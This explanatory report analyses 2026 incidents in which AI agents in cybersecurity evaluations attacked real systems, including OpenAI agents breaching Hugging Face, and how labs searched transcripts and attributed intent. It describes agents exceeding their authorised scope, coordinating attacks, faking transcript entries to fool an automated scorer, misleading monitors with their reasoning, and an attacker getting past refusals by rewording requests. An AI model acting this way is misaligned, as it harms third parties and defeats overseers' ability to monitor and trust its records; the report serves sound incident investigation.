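On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about replacing those credentials. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own incident. OpenAI realised at that point that the two incidents were the same, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). Hugging Face then added that OpenAI's Artifactory hostname and the same Organization 1 account had appeared in its investigation.

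In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". That was true of the activity on its own network, but OpenAI's later report shows that it relied on information from Hugging Face to connect that activity to the intrusion there.

### How strong the three links were

The replaced credentials were a good lead but weak proof. Hugging Face had begun replacing its secrets broadly as a precaution, so some of the replaced credentials may never have been stolen. OpenAI writes that Hugging Face knew an attacker had taken these two, which strengthens the link. The link is stronger still if they came from inside Hugging Face's systems, because few people could have had them. But the agents had also collected 14 users' tokens from a public dataset, where any other intruder could have found them. OpenAI's report does not specify which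 source these two came from, and describes the match only as making it "possible" that the companies were investigating the same incident.

The traces of the attack included the hostname, or network name, of OpenAI's package server, which would be odd to find in an unrelated attack. But OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, so its servers might have contacted the platform for ordinary reasons. A criminal could also have broken into the package server and used it as a relay, which would have made OpenAI another victim. The hostname was therefore strong evidence that OpenAI's infrastructure was involved, but much weaker evidence that its agents were responsible.

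The shared account was the strongest of the three pieces of evidence. Both companies had found the same account on an outside service, each through its own investigation. The account's login details had been exposed online, so a second intruder could have used it too, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if they had done so around the same time and in an attack on the same company.

The three links reinforce one another but aren't fully independent, because OpenAI found the credentials in the shared account. A second intruder using that account could explain both of those links. Even together, the three links show only that the same intruder was active in both networks, and a criminal who had first broken into OpenAI could have left them all.

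The transcripts ruled that out, because they contain the agents' commands and reasoning as they attacked Hugging Face. METR's investigators read them independently of OpenAI's staff. Some agents had tampered with parts of their records, but the cases METR found were small in scale and could hardly account for an attack involving hundreds of agents.

### The outside accounts and machines

Two intermediate systems made the agents harder to trace and later supplied much of the evidence. The first was the sandbox on Modal, which a customer had set up to run CyberGym. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that the customer had left it open to anyone on the internet without a password (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agents first ran code there on 9 July. They then used it to relay requests and publish results, so their connections to Hugging Face didn't have to come from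 OpenAI.

Hugging Face had to be careful in describing who was at fault. Its timeline originally placed the sandbox "on a third-party provider's infrastructure", as Willison (2026) quoted it in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* on 28 July. When Schneier quoted it on 3 August, the wording was "hosted by a user of a third-party infrastructure provider". The change matters to Modal because the first version could suggest that its platform had failed.

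The second stepping stone was the Organization 1 account. The agents found its login details in a public archive of pasted text and used the account from 9 to 13 July to store credentials and attack files. Some of those files were for use against Hugging Face and others against OpenAI's own package server, which is why investigators at both companies came across the account. OpenAI has not named Organization 1, so outsiders can't ask it what is in its logs.

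### Separating the two models

Hugging Face could not have worked out from its logs how much each model had done. Agents on both models shared credentials and techniques through the message board, so the same method could come from either model. OpenAI could tell the two models' actions apart because a laboratory knows which model it assigned to each run. Investigators can match an action in the victim's logs to a transcript by time and content, then look up which model produced that transcript.

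By OpenAI's account, agents on the internal research model carried out the main attack. They found the first way into Hugging Face's machines, created the command channel and spread to other systems. The role of GPT-5.6 Sol was smaller:

- One agent checked that exposed user credentials worked and created a new repository on Hugging Face.
- Another reproduced an existing attack to run code on a different machine. It obtained some credentials, but the system refused its attempts to go further.
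- A third copied some rows from a private dataset into a public one.
- A fourth used a credential from the message board to read ten protected rows of a dataset for testing models.

These shares reflect who carried out each action, not who made it possible. For example, the fourth agent relied on a credential that someone else had posted. GPT-5.6 Sol's actions would have been harmful even on their own, since they included running code on a Hugging Face machine and exposing private data.

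The accounts also describe the main model differently, which can mislead readers who compare them. OpenAI first described it as "pre-release", then clarified on 28 July that it had never intended to release the model. The model is "Internal Model 1" in OpenAI's summary and "HPIM" (highly persistent internal model) in METR's report. Another internal model attacked OpenAI's network on 19 July, but OpenAI does not count it as part of the attack on Hugging Face.

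### Where the accounts differ

Three detailed accounts now exist, and each rests on different evidence.

| Account | Main evidence | Period | Important limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 27 July | Its own logs and those from the Modal customer's sandbox | 9–13 July | Could not see inside OpenAI, which contributed to the post-mortem |
| OpenAI, 26 August | Internal logs, transcripts and files from the staging account | April to late July | The company was investigating itself, with outside advisers it had engaged |
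| METR with Redwood Research, 26 August | About 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files | 26 June–13 July, with almost all the transcripts from 7 July onwards | Did not examine the extent of the breach or OpenAI's response |

The accounts differ most on the number of attackers. Hugging Face describes "an autonomous AI agent" that rebuilt its tools and carried on each time it lost a sandbox. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The intruder that Hugging Face took for one agent was at least partly a group of agents reading one another's notes. Many agents using the same base and methods can easily look like one in a victim's logs, which show what reached its machines.

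The accounts also disagree about motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, as did OpenAI's July statement. METR found that the agents seemed more interested in how the test was scored. Many had already worked out the secret answers but believed that the scorer would reject an answer obtained by cheating, so they were looking for a way to fool it. METR's account deserves more weight here because its investigators had access to the agents' reasoning. OpenAI's August summary describes both motives.

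The published accounts also disagree on some times. According to noze, Hugging Face says the agents were running commands with full control of the Modal customer's sandbox from 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI's timeline lists their first code execution there at 08:30 and their first confirmed full control at 11:34. Hugging Face had logs from the machine itself, so its earlier time is probably more accurate, and OpenAI's may be the earliest it could confirm. Willison lists OpenAI's customer enquiry under 16 July, but OpenAI's report dates it to 17 July.

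A difference over source code matters more in practice. According to noze's summary, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes or branches in its repositories. OpenAI reports that agents modified a private repository and proposed a change, which triggered an automated process, before the proposal was closed and the branch deleted. Both accounts can be true if the review covered only what remained afterwards. But a company that has to tell customers whether an intruder altered its code needs to search the history of deleted branches too.

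METR provides the main outside check on OpenAI's account, although OpenAI chose the dates in scope and could redact non-public information. The investigators took no payment but used free access to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to help analyse the evidence. They did not see OpenAI's report before it was published. Their work confirms that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and describes how the agents cooperated, but it doesn't cover the missed signals before 26 June or the matching of evidence on 20 July. eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* reported that Hugging Face had asked for the agents' records and that OpenAI had not publicly agreed to release them.

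## How laboratories search their own records for intrusions nobody reported

Hugging Face discovered its intruder during the attack and kept the logs, but at least two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into noticed nothing. In such cases, the laboratory's transcripts may be the only evidence of an intrusion, and no victim will report it, so the laboratory has to search its records without knowing whether there is anything to find.

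Anthropic has published the most detail about such a search. Before that search, it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### Anthropic's first search

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July 2026 prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic started on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, and had identified three incidents by 24 July. It reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six that had led to break-ins. Four of the six hit the same company and counted as one incident, and the other two were separate incidents.

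All six runs took place in Irregular's environments, which were connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the connection until the search. In one incident, the agent's own container was connected directly. In another, the agent reached the internet through the machines it was supposed to attack, so checking only the agent's own machine could have missed the connection.

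The table includes a fourth incident, which Anthropic found later.

| Model | How it came to a real system | What it did there |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | The invented target shared a name with a real company's website | Took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data |
| Claude Mythos 5, one run | It published a malicious package on PyPI, hoping the invented company would install it | The package ran on 15 outside systems, and credentials from one of them got the agent into a security company's live database |
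| Internal research model, one run | It lost contact with its target and scanned about 9,000 others | Broke into one company's application, downloaded files and installed a remote-control script |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6, one run | It accidentally knocked its target offline and looked for another way to the flag | Gained administrator access to a third party's machine, took more credentials, changed settings and read one person's personal information |

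The methods were basic. For example, the internal research model read credentials from an exposed debug page and used SQL injection, which means inserting database commands into a web application's input.

Anthropic found the first three incidents within a day, but took much longer to work out what the agents had done. In September, it updated its July account of the Opus 4.7 incident to say that in one run the agent had downloaded all the users' email addresses, copied chat histories and deleted a user's account. A company told only that someone read its data has no reason to restore anything from a backup. The September report also revised Anthropic's explanation of why the models acted as they did. A day later, Anthropic corrected two details: the internal research model had got into one neighbouring system, not several, and PyPI had removed the package in under an hour, not about 90 minutes.

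### The incident the first search missed

With so many transcripts and little time, Anthropic had relied on what it calls an agentic search, in which AI agents decide what to look for and where instead of applying one fixed test to every record. This is fast, but it doesn't guarantee that every record gets checked. The agents missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across the set in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an outside organization. It contained the fourth incident, which dated from January and was Anthropic's oldest known intrusion.

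Runs in which the agent got stuck or asked to stop are a sensible place to start a search. In the January run, the agent knocked its target offline, recognised that the task was impossible and tried to end it. The command failed because the harness was misconfigured, and the agent tried to give up seven more times. The internal research model also lost its target, which shut down automatically after 24 hours, and Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions without finding the flag.

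Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as before. The transcripts came from its Frontier Red Team, many evaluations unrelated to hacking, training environments, and subagents, which are helper agents that a main agent starts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that contained signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts in the second stage.

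This search found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity". That wording does not exclude less severe cases, and on 9 October Anthropic disclosed some that involved real websites.

### The steps of a search

Combining what worked and failed in the disclosed cases gives a procedure with five steps.

1. Define the population. List every environment where an agent could run commands, including those of contractors, and test each one's internet connection instead of trusting its documentation. Work out how many transcripts each environment should have produced, so that a missing batch shows up as a shortfall.

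2. Find signs of outside contact. Search for public addresses, domain names, new accounts and software downloads. Don't exclude a name just because it belongs to the fictional scenario, since that would have hidden the Opus 4.7 incident. Check which address the name led to.

3. Read the candidates from beginning to end. Mythos 5 reached the internet around its 30th action out of nearly 1,900, while the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely turned on the real company only after more than 1,800.

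4. Match them to network logs, which can show which connections succeeded and how much data moved. If the traffic left through a contractor's machines, the contractor has the logs. They also provide a check on an agent that altered its own transcript, as some of OpenAI's did on a small scale.

5. Identify the owner of each address. Public registration records often name a cloud company instead of the customer using the address. Cloud addresses also change hands, so the provider needs the exact time of the connection to find the right customer. For a January intrusion discovered in August, the current user may be the wrong one.

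In the second step, searching for dangerous behaviour instead of outside contact works badly for hacking tests, because the agent is supposed to attack things. Anthropic tried the filters that protect its public models on transcripts of its first three incidents. The filters raised an alarm within the first 7,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), probably because the instructions described an offensive exercise. They also flagged many actions from before the agents had reached the internet. Such filters would flag a large share of the innocent runs too. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the same flaw in existing monitoring tools, which treat most of a model's legitimate attacks as problems.

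What the agent wrote can also mislead a model that reads the candidates. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because the agent's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the commands and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. But the same monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's break-in if that agent had not noticed the harm and written about it. It is safer to have the monitor read each candidate twice, once with the reasoning and once without.

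The details of one intrusion can help laboratories find others. Opus 4.7 found accounts on the real company's system with addresses such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left. Searching every transcript for the victim's domain name and for any account or key used in the attack may find runs that the original test missed.

### Why the search produces so many false alarms

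Six runs in 141,006 is about 4 in 100,000. Suppose a filter catches all six and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the innocent runs. It will flag about 141 innocent runs, so only 6 of the 147 candidates, or about 1 in 25, will be real. The proportion changes greatly with the size of the search:

| Records searched | Known real cases | False alarms at 0.1% | Share of candidates that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
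| 122 runs (AISI) | 10 | 0.1 | Nearly all |
| 141,006 runs (Anthropic, July) | 6 | 141 | 1 in 25 |
| 9.2 million transcripts (Anthropic, second stage) | 7 | 9,200 | About 1 in 1,300 |
| 481 million transcripts (Anthropic, without a first stage) | 7 | 481,000 | About 1 in 69,000 |

The 0.1% rate is an assumption, and the bottom two rows are rough because one run can produce several transcripts. The table still shows why Anthropic searched in stages. A test for web addresses, which takes little compute, removed 98% of the records before the more compute-intensive reading began.

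The runs behind Anthropic's incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so their transcripts take a long time to read. If each took two hours, one person could read 147 candidates in a little more than seven weeks of full-time work, but 9,200 would take about nine years. At that scale, models have to do most of the reading, and people see only what the models pass on.

Reviewers who find that nearly every alarm is false may also start dismissing real ones. Anthropic describes this happening in related work, where automated monitors check its training environments for flaws. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. A laboratory can guard against this by having two people read each candidate independently, or by recording the reason for each dismissal so that someone else can check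 it.

### What "nothing more found" can mean

Reading a random sample is a poor way to show that a search missed nothing, because the cases are so rare. A reviewer would have to read about 55,000 of the 141,006 runs to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the six. Anthropic's earlier practice of reviewing samples had the same weakness. Anthropic did not say how large those samples were, but a 5% sample would have had about a 26% chance of including any of the six.

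The wider search found all four known incidents, which is some evidence that it works, but four is a small sample. A search that detected only 70% of incidents would still find all four about 24% of the time (0.7⁴), and one that detected half would do so about 6% of the time. The search's designers also already knew what these four incidents looked like.

A stronger test would be to plant realistic transcripts of invented break-ins among the real records, without telling the people or models searching them which are invented. If the search finds all of 100 planted cases, the laboratory can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 3% of similar cases. The search may still miss a kind of intrusion that nobody thought to invent. For example, a tool might read a web address from a settings file, so the address never appears in the transcript for the first stage to find.

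Planted transcripts also don't reveal when a search has left out a set of records, since nobody plants them in records everyone has overlooked. Anthropic missed the January incident because it had overlooked a set of records.

A laboratory that reports finding no further intrusions should therefore state the number and type of records it searched, the period they cover, the signs it looked for, the share of test cases it detected and the minimum severity it counted. Anthropic's summary of its September search covers much of this but includes no estimate of how many intrusions either stage would have missed.

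### What AISI found in a much smaller set

AISI had much easier records to search. Its report on the July incident confirms the widely quoted figure of 10 runs out of 122, and counts 19 unapproved actions in those 10 runs. The 122 runs tested seven models on two simulated networks. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35. Because 8% of runs were affected and there were only 122 to check, AISI could combine an automated scan of all the transcripts with manual review by experts.

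On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from and where it is going. Within an hour of the alert, the staff running the test had stopped every run and isolated the machines. Tor hid the data's destination, so they had to read the agent's transcript to learn what it had done. They found that it had proposed malicious code to a real project on GitHub.

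AISI was partly lucky to get the alert when it did. The agent had been active since 25 July, and if it hadn't used Tor to get around GitHub's restrictions, the alert might have come later or not at all. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the summer's incidents had this in common: "they weren't being monitored". AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute has since added real-time monitoring and resumed most of its tests.

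The 10 runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI (2026) explains that GPT-5.6 Sol picked up a GitHub access token that another company's agent had left exposed. The 8% is therefore a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur in separate tests. It also covers only one evaluation, and AISI was still auditing older ones when it published its report.

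### What Meta and Irregular have disclosed

A laboratory can fail to notice incidents involving its own model when an outside evaluator runs the tests. OpenAI learned of its August incidents from the testers. On 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic, Irregular told OpenAI that one of its models had broken into a real website whose name matched that of an invented target. On 3 August, AISI told OpenAI about the GPT-5.6 Sol run.

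Meta's incident also came from Irregular's environment. Meta said its model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service", Pardesi, Sultan and Dey reported for Reuters. Earlier the same day, *The Information*, citing unnamed sources, had identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it altered the victim's internal systems. Meta did not mention altered systems in the statement Reuters quoted. Irregular told Reuters that the incident was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" Anthropic had already disclosed.

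Two days later, US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with questions that would test how thorough the company's search had been. She asked for complete transcripts and a timeline with exact times. She also asked whether Meta was confident it had identified the full extent of the access, and whether any of its models had done something similar before.

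In its own account, published later in August, Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, are consistent with that rate. But Irregular doesn't say how many simulations it ran, so readers can't calculate the number of incidents.

Parts of Irregular's account are hard to reconcile with what its customers have published. Irregular writes that the issue came from "a single evaluation scenario". Anthropic says its first three incidents each involved a different fictional scenario, and the January run was another challenge. A shared mistake in the network settings could have caused all four, but fixing or withdrawing one scenario would not have been enough. Irregular also writes that it waited for public comments from "all relevant customers". Google disclosed its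 three break-ins on 18 September, so in August Irregular either did not know about them or did not count Google as a relevant customer.

Irregular says there are "no active issues", although its audit is still open. Both can be true, because an evaluator can close a faulty connection before finding everything that passed through it. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who objected that "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". That is slightly too harsh, since readers can compare the post with the laboratories' disclosures, though they can't check the audit itself.

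### Whether outsiders can check a search

An outside investigator who sees only the transcripts a laboratory has selected can check how it described those incidents, but not whether it missed others. Anthropic's agreement with METR goes further by covering transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowing employees to share confidential information. The initial term is eight weeks, which both sides can agree to extend. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reported in October that Anthropic was also giving METR's researchers employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews. With that access, investigators could in principle choose their own records, run a different first-stage test or plant their own test cases.

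Earlier reviewers had much less access than this. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, but did neither.

Investigators with good access may still be unable to publish what they saw. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what they removed. Readers of a report on a transcript search would similarly have to take some of its conclusions on trust.

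Evaluators like METR also run agents, so they need to search their own records for intrusions too. At the end of August, METR (2026) wrote that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties in its evaluations, and promised a more detailed update.

The cost of searching is another obstacle. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that almost no other developer could search on this scale, and a laboratory that never searches may have nothing to report. But smaller developers have fewer transcripts, and a first-stage test for public addresses needs only ordinary text search, not an advanced model.

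People outside the laboratories can sometimes find the packages, accounts and messages that agents leave on public services. The Next Web reports that researchers have said OpenAI's agents used at least ten sites the company had not disclosed. Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could study it, but in July it said it was holding back the rest for now to protect the victims. A laboratory could publish the dates of its agents' traffic and the addresses it came from, without naming any victim, so that other organisations could check their own logs. The organisation hit in January would have needed to keep its logs until at least August to use this information.

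## Establishing whether a person directed the agent

A laboratory that searches its own records already knows who started each agent and what task that person set. Other investigators have to find this out, and they can't do so from the intruder's commands alone.

### Degrees of direction

A person can decide almost everything an agent attacks, or almost nothing.

| What the person chose | What the agent chose | Example |
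|---|---|---|
| The target, and often whether to take the major steps | How to get in and what to look for | The espionage campaign GTG-1002, described below |
| Only a goal, such as stealing cryptocurrency | Some or all of the victims, and the methods | A group of agents that took tasks over Telegram |
| A task that had nothing to do with the victim | The victim and the methods | The laboratories' security tests |

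CloudSEK, a security company, reported the Telegram case. The operator sent tasks through the messaging service, and the agents carried out whole intrusions unattended. The agents attacked some victims for their value and others because they were easy to reach, and focused heavily on cryptocurrency organisations. Even if the operator never named a particular victim, they clearly intended the agents to attack someone.

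In the laboratories' tests, the agent's task was unrelated to the real victim but did involve hacking. These cases therefore differ from one in which an agent breaks into a company while doing a task that doesn't involve hacking, such as booking a flight.

An agent's orders may also come from another agent. In the July attack on Hugging Face, one agent sent hundreds of assignments to others over a message board. Of the 30 agents METR sampled, 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator. The agents also announced holds and vetoes. One asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and another refused. An outsider reading those messages could reasonably have suspected that a person was giving the orders, so investigators need to trace each order back to its source.

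A person can also become involved after an agent starts. Someone who learns that an agent is inside another company's systems and lets it continue has tolerated the intrusion, much like a state on Healey's scale that knows about attacks and ignores them.

### Evidence of a person's decisions

The best evidence is the instructions themselves, which coding agents often save on the machine where they run. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stores the time, exact command and full output of every action by default, according to *Claude Code Session Logs as a Forensic Artifact* (2026). Cisco Talos, a security research group, has collected many such logs from attackers' machines after the attackers accidentally exposed them online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

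These logs can prove that a person authorised the agent without proving that they knew what it did, because users often give an agent broad permission at the start of a session and don't review each action.

Without the agent's instructions, investigators have to infer a person's decisions from other evidence. If an intruder maps a network at machine speed, stops for ten minutes and then starts using stolen passwords, the pause may mean that someone was reading the results. But a usage limit or a crashed harness would cause the same pause. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped at once, and METR thinks an outside process probably killed them. Pauses are better evidence of a person if they come before the same kind of step at several victims.

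Payment records can help too, but what happens to the stolen data is often more revealing. In CloudSEK's case, credentials, keys to cryptocurrency wallets and the proceeds of cryptocurrency mining all went back to the operator. When an agent steals credentials to finish a test, no one is planning to sell them. The absence of a sale is much weaker evidence that no one directed the agent, because a spy may keep the data.

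### GTG-1002: people chose the targets

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used Claude Code, and named the group behind it GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

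People chose the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen credentials to go further into a network, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting a database, and the person spent 5 to 20 minutes.

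In these examples, the person's share of the time is between about 1% and 14%. Anthropic estimated that people did 10 to 20% of the work in the whole campaign. It based its figures on the pace and volume of requests and on patterns of activity, but it didn't publish the calculation. A person's share of the work doesn't measure how much control they had. Someone who picks a victim and approves the break-in has directed it, even if the approval took two minutes.

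The operators hid their purpose from the model. They claimed to work for legitimate security companies, and their software split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. An investigator who read only one of those tasks could have mistaken it for an authorised test. The purpose became clear only when someone examined the sessions together.

Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group, but its full report gives no specific evidence for this. The report describes the operation as well resourced and professionally coordinated, and mentions signs that the group handed its access to other teams, but those features would fit several governments. The report also contains no indicators of compromise, and Check Point Research, part of a security company, says independent researchers disputed the disclosure for that reason.

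The critics have a good point about the attribution to China. Publishing indicators of compromise, such as addresses, file names and account names, would have let outsiders compare GTG-1002 with known groups and let other organisations search their own logs. Mandiant gave readers much more to examine when it linked APT1 to a Chinese army unit. The criticism is weaker against the claim that people directed the attack, because Anthropic could see those people's prompts and approvals, which indicators of compromise would not contain. Anthropic could have supported that claim by publishing some of the prompts with the victims' details removed.

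### The recovered logs of an attack on 14 companies

In a 2026 case, outside researchers obtained the attacker's prompts. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* is the original account, written by a team at the security company OpenAnalysis. An attacker had taken over a server belonging to a friend of the team and was using it as a base. The friend copied the attacker's working directory before cleaning the machine. Because the attacker had installed Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex on the server, the directory held complete logs of more than 1,000 sessions. The material documented breaches of at least 14 companies.

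The attacker supplied the targets and goals, according to a summary in VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft*. The prompts were often vague. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) quotes the researchers' finding that the attacker let Claude "fill in the gaps", which included finding weaknesses, writing code to exploit them and collecting credentials. The attacker therefore directed the break-ins without needing to understand how they worked.

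Every request described the work as an authorised red-team exercise, an attack that a company commissions to test its own defences. OALABS Research observes that such an exercise often differs from a ransomware attack only in who pays for the report. The logs contain only ten policy violations, nine from Claude and one from Codex, and the attacker got past them by rewording the request.

Investigators therefore need evidence from outside the conversation. A genuine exercise should have a contract, a list of permitted systems and a client who can confirm both. In this case the attacker also asked Claude to estimate how much ransom the stolen data might bring, and Claude ranked the companies by dollar value in a report titled "Goldmine". Such a ranking is hard to explain as work for any of those companies. Help Net Security reported no sign in the logs that the attacker had made any money,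 so the prompts are the better evidence of purpose here.

Working out who had typed the prompts took more care, because the attacker had stolen the Claude installation too. It had belonged to a software developer who used it for website design and other harmless projects. Someone broke into the developer's server on 2 February 2026, and on 16 February the whole server was copied to a machine the attacker controlled, so the developer's sessions and the attacker's were in the same folders.

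An investigator who treated the sessions as one person's work could have accused the developer of 14 break-ins. The researchers avoided this mistake by putting the sessions in chronological order. The logs also contained a résumé and job applications, which pointed to the attacker when combined with a home internet address. A résumé in logs like these is useful only if investigators can show whose session it came from.

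### Why Anthropic changed its account

The prompts in these two cases were good evidence of what a person wanted. An agent's written reasoning is much weaker evidence of why it acted, as Anthropic found in its own tests.

In July 2026 Anthropic said that the incidents it had found were closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. Claude had repeatedly called the internet a simulation, and Anthropic took this to mean that Claude believed its targets were part of the exercise. But Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that every prompt had described the environment as a simulation without internet access, so the models were partly repeating what they had been told.

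In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards calling the internet simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

Several tests changed Anthropic's view. The most detailed concerned Mythos 5, the model that published a malicious package on PyPI. Anthropic showed each result the model had received during the incident to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. The model could interpret the evidence correctly but usually didn't during the task.

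Anthropic also restarted the model from chosen points in the transcript after editing what it had just seen. One edit added stronger evidence that the internet was real when Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays, with or without the extra evidence. If a sincere belief in the simulation had been the main reason for its actions, weakening that belief should have changed its behavior more.

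The belief did matter at the extreme, when Anthropic added a line stating plainly that the host was on the public internet. The model then never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

In a third set of tests, Anthropic paused the transcript and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Up to 88% of its answers acknowledged this possibility soon after it had committed to the plan, but almost none did by the time it published the package. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers normally, but in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note that operators would not read.

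Anthropic then used interpretability tools, which try to translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the tools detected a signal that the environment was real. Anthropic considers this weak evidence because such tools can produce convincing but false explanations.

The other models had different problems. Opus 4.7 knew it was attacking a real company but assumed it had permission. In replays, adding a record of the company's long history made almost no difference, while a banner forbidding access reduced the share of runs in which the model acted against the site from about 69% to 23%. Calling both incidents "mistakes about the simulation" would have hidden the fact that Opus 4.7 knew its target was real.

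A single transcript records what an agent did once, and the same agent might usually do something else. In one transcript, the internal research model stopped when it recognised a real company's name, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

These tests are limited because the replays contained artificial edits and other models graded most of the answers. Anthropic was also investigating its own products, but its revised account is easier to believe because it is less favourable to the company than the one it replaced.

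The reassessment concerns why the models continued, not whether anyone at Anthropic directed them to target real companies. The evidence on the second question is in the prompts, which set fictional scenarios, and the transcripts, which contain no human messages between the agents' actions. However, the people who wrote the prompts did not specify in any of them which systems were off limits.

### Altered records and the limits of METR's access

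An agent's reasoning may be misleading even when the record of its actions is accurate, but in the Hugging Face case some of the records of actions were false too. METR, working with a researcher from Redwood Research, found faked entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had found ways to make a transcript misreport what the machine had done. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript recorded the output as "SPOOFTEST".

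All the fakes METR found were small experiments like this one. The agents were trying to fool the test's automated scorer, which they wrongly thought would read their transcripts. METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to deceive people, but a fake good enough to fool a scorer could also mislead an investigator. The 7% figure is probably too low, because METR's search missed several cases that METR later found by other means. METR found no agent that had succeeded in rewriting earlier entries, but could not rule this out.

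METR's access also limited what it could establish:

- Its investigators could not run the main model, so they could not replay its decisions as Anthropic had done with Claude.
- They could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to request data.
- Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, and individual actions had no recorded times. METR estimated the times and checked its method against exact times for 20 actions.
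- OpenAI withheld some information about how it had trained and used the main model. The agreed questions also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training.

One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. This training could explain why they accepted one another's orders, but METR could not investigate it.

Another difficulty was that the AI agents METR used to read the transcripts often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made it look harmless. An analysis agent suggested that this was less worrying because the change had been approved on the message board. The approval came from other agents, which had no authority over Hugging Face's code.

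METR still found good evidence that the agents had exceeded their instructions, which were to use one specified vulnerability against their assigned target. One agent wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but continued because its task was impossible and other agents were doing it.

### Checking a transcript against other records

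Investigators can test a transcript by comparing it with logs that the agent could not write to. The most useful are usually the victim's logs and those of the network gateway through which traffic leaves the test environment. If the transcript shows a harmless command at the moment the gateway recorded a large upload, the gateway's record is more likely to be accurate. Timing can also expose a fake. The command that returned "SPOOFTEST" included a pause, but its result came back immediately.

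The model provider's copy of the transcript is good evidence of what the model wrote and what text it received, but it is not fully independent of the agent. If an agent faked a result before the harness sent it to the model, the provider's copy would contain the same fake.

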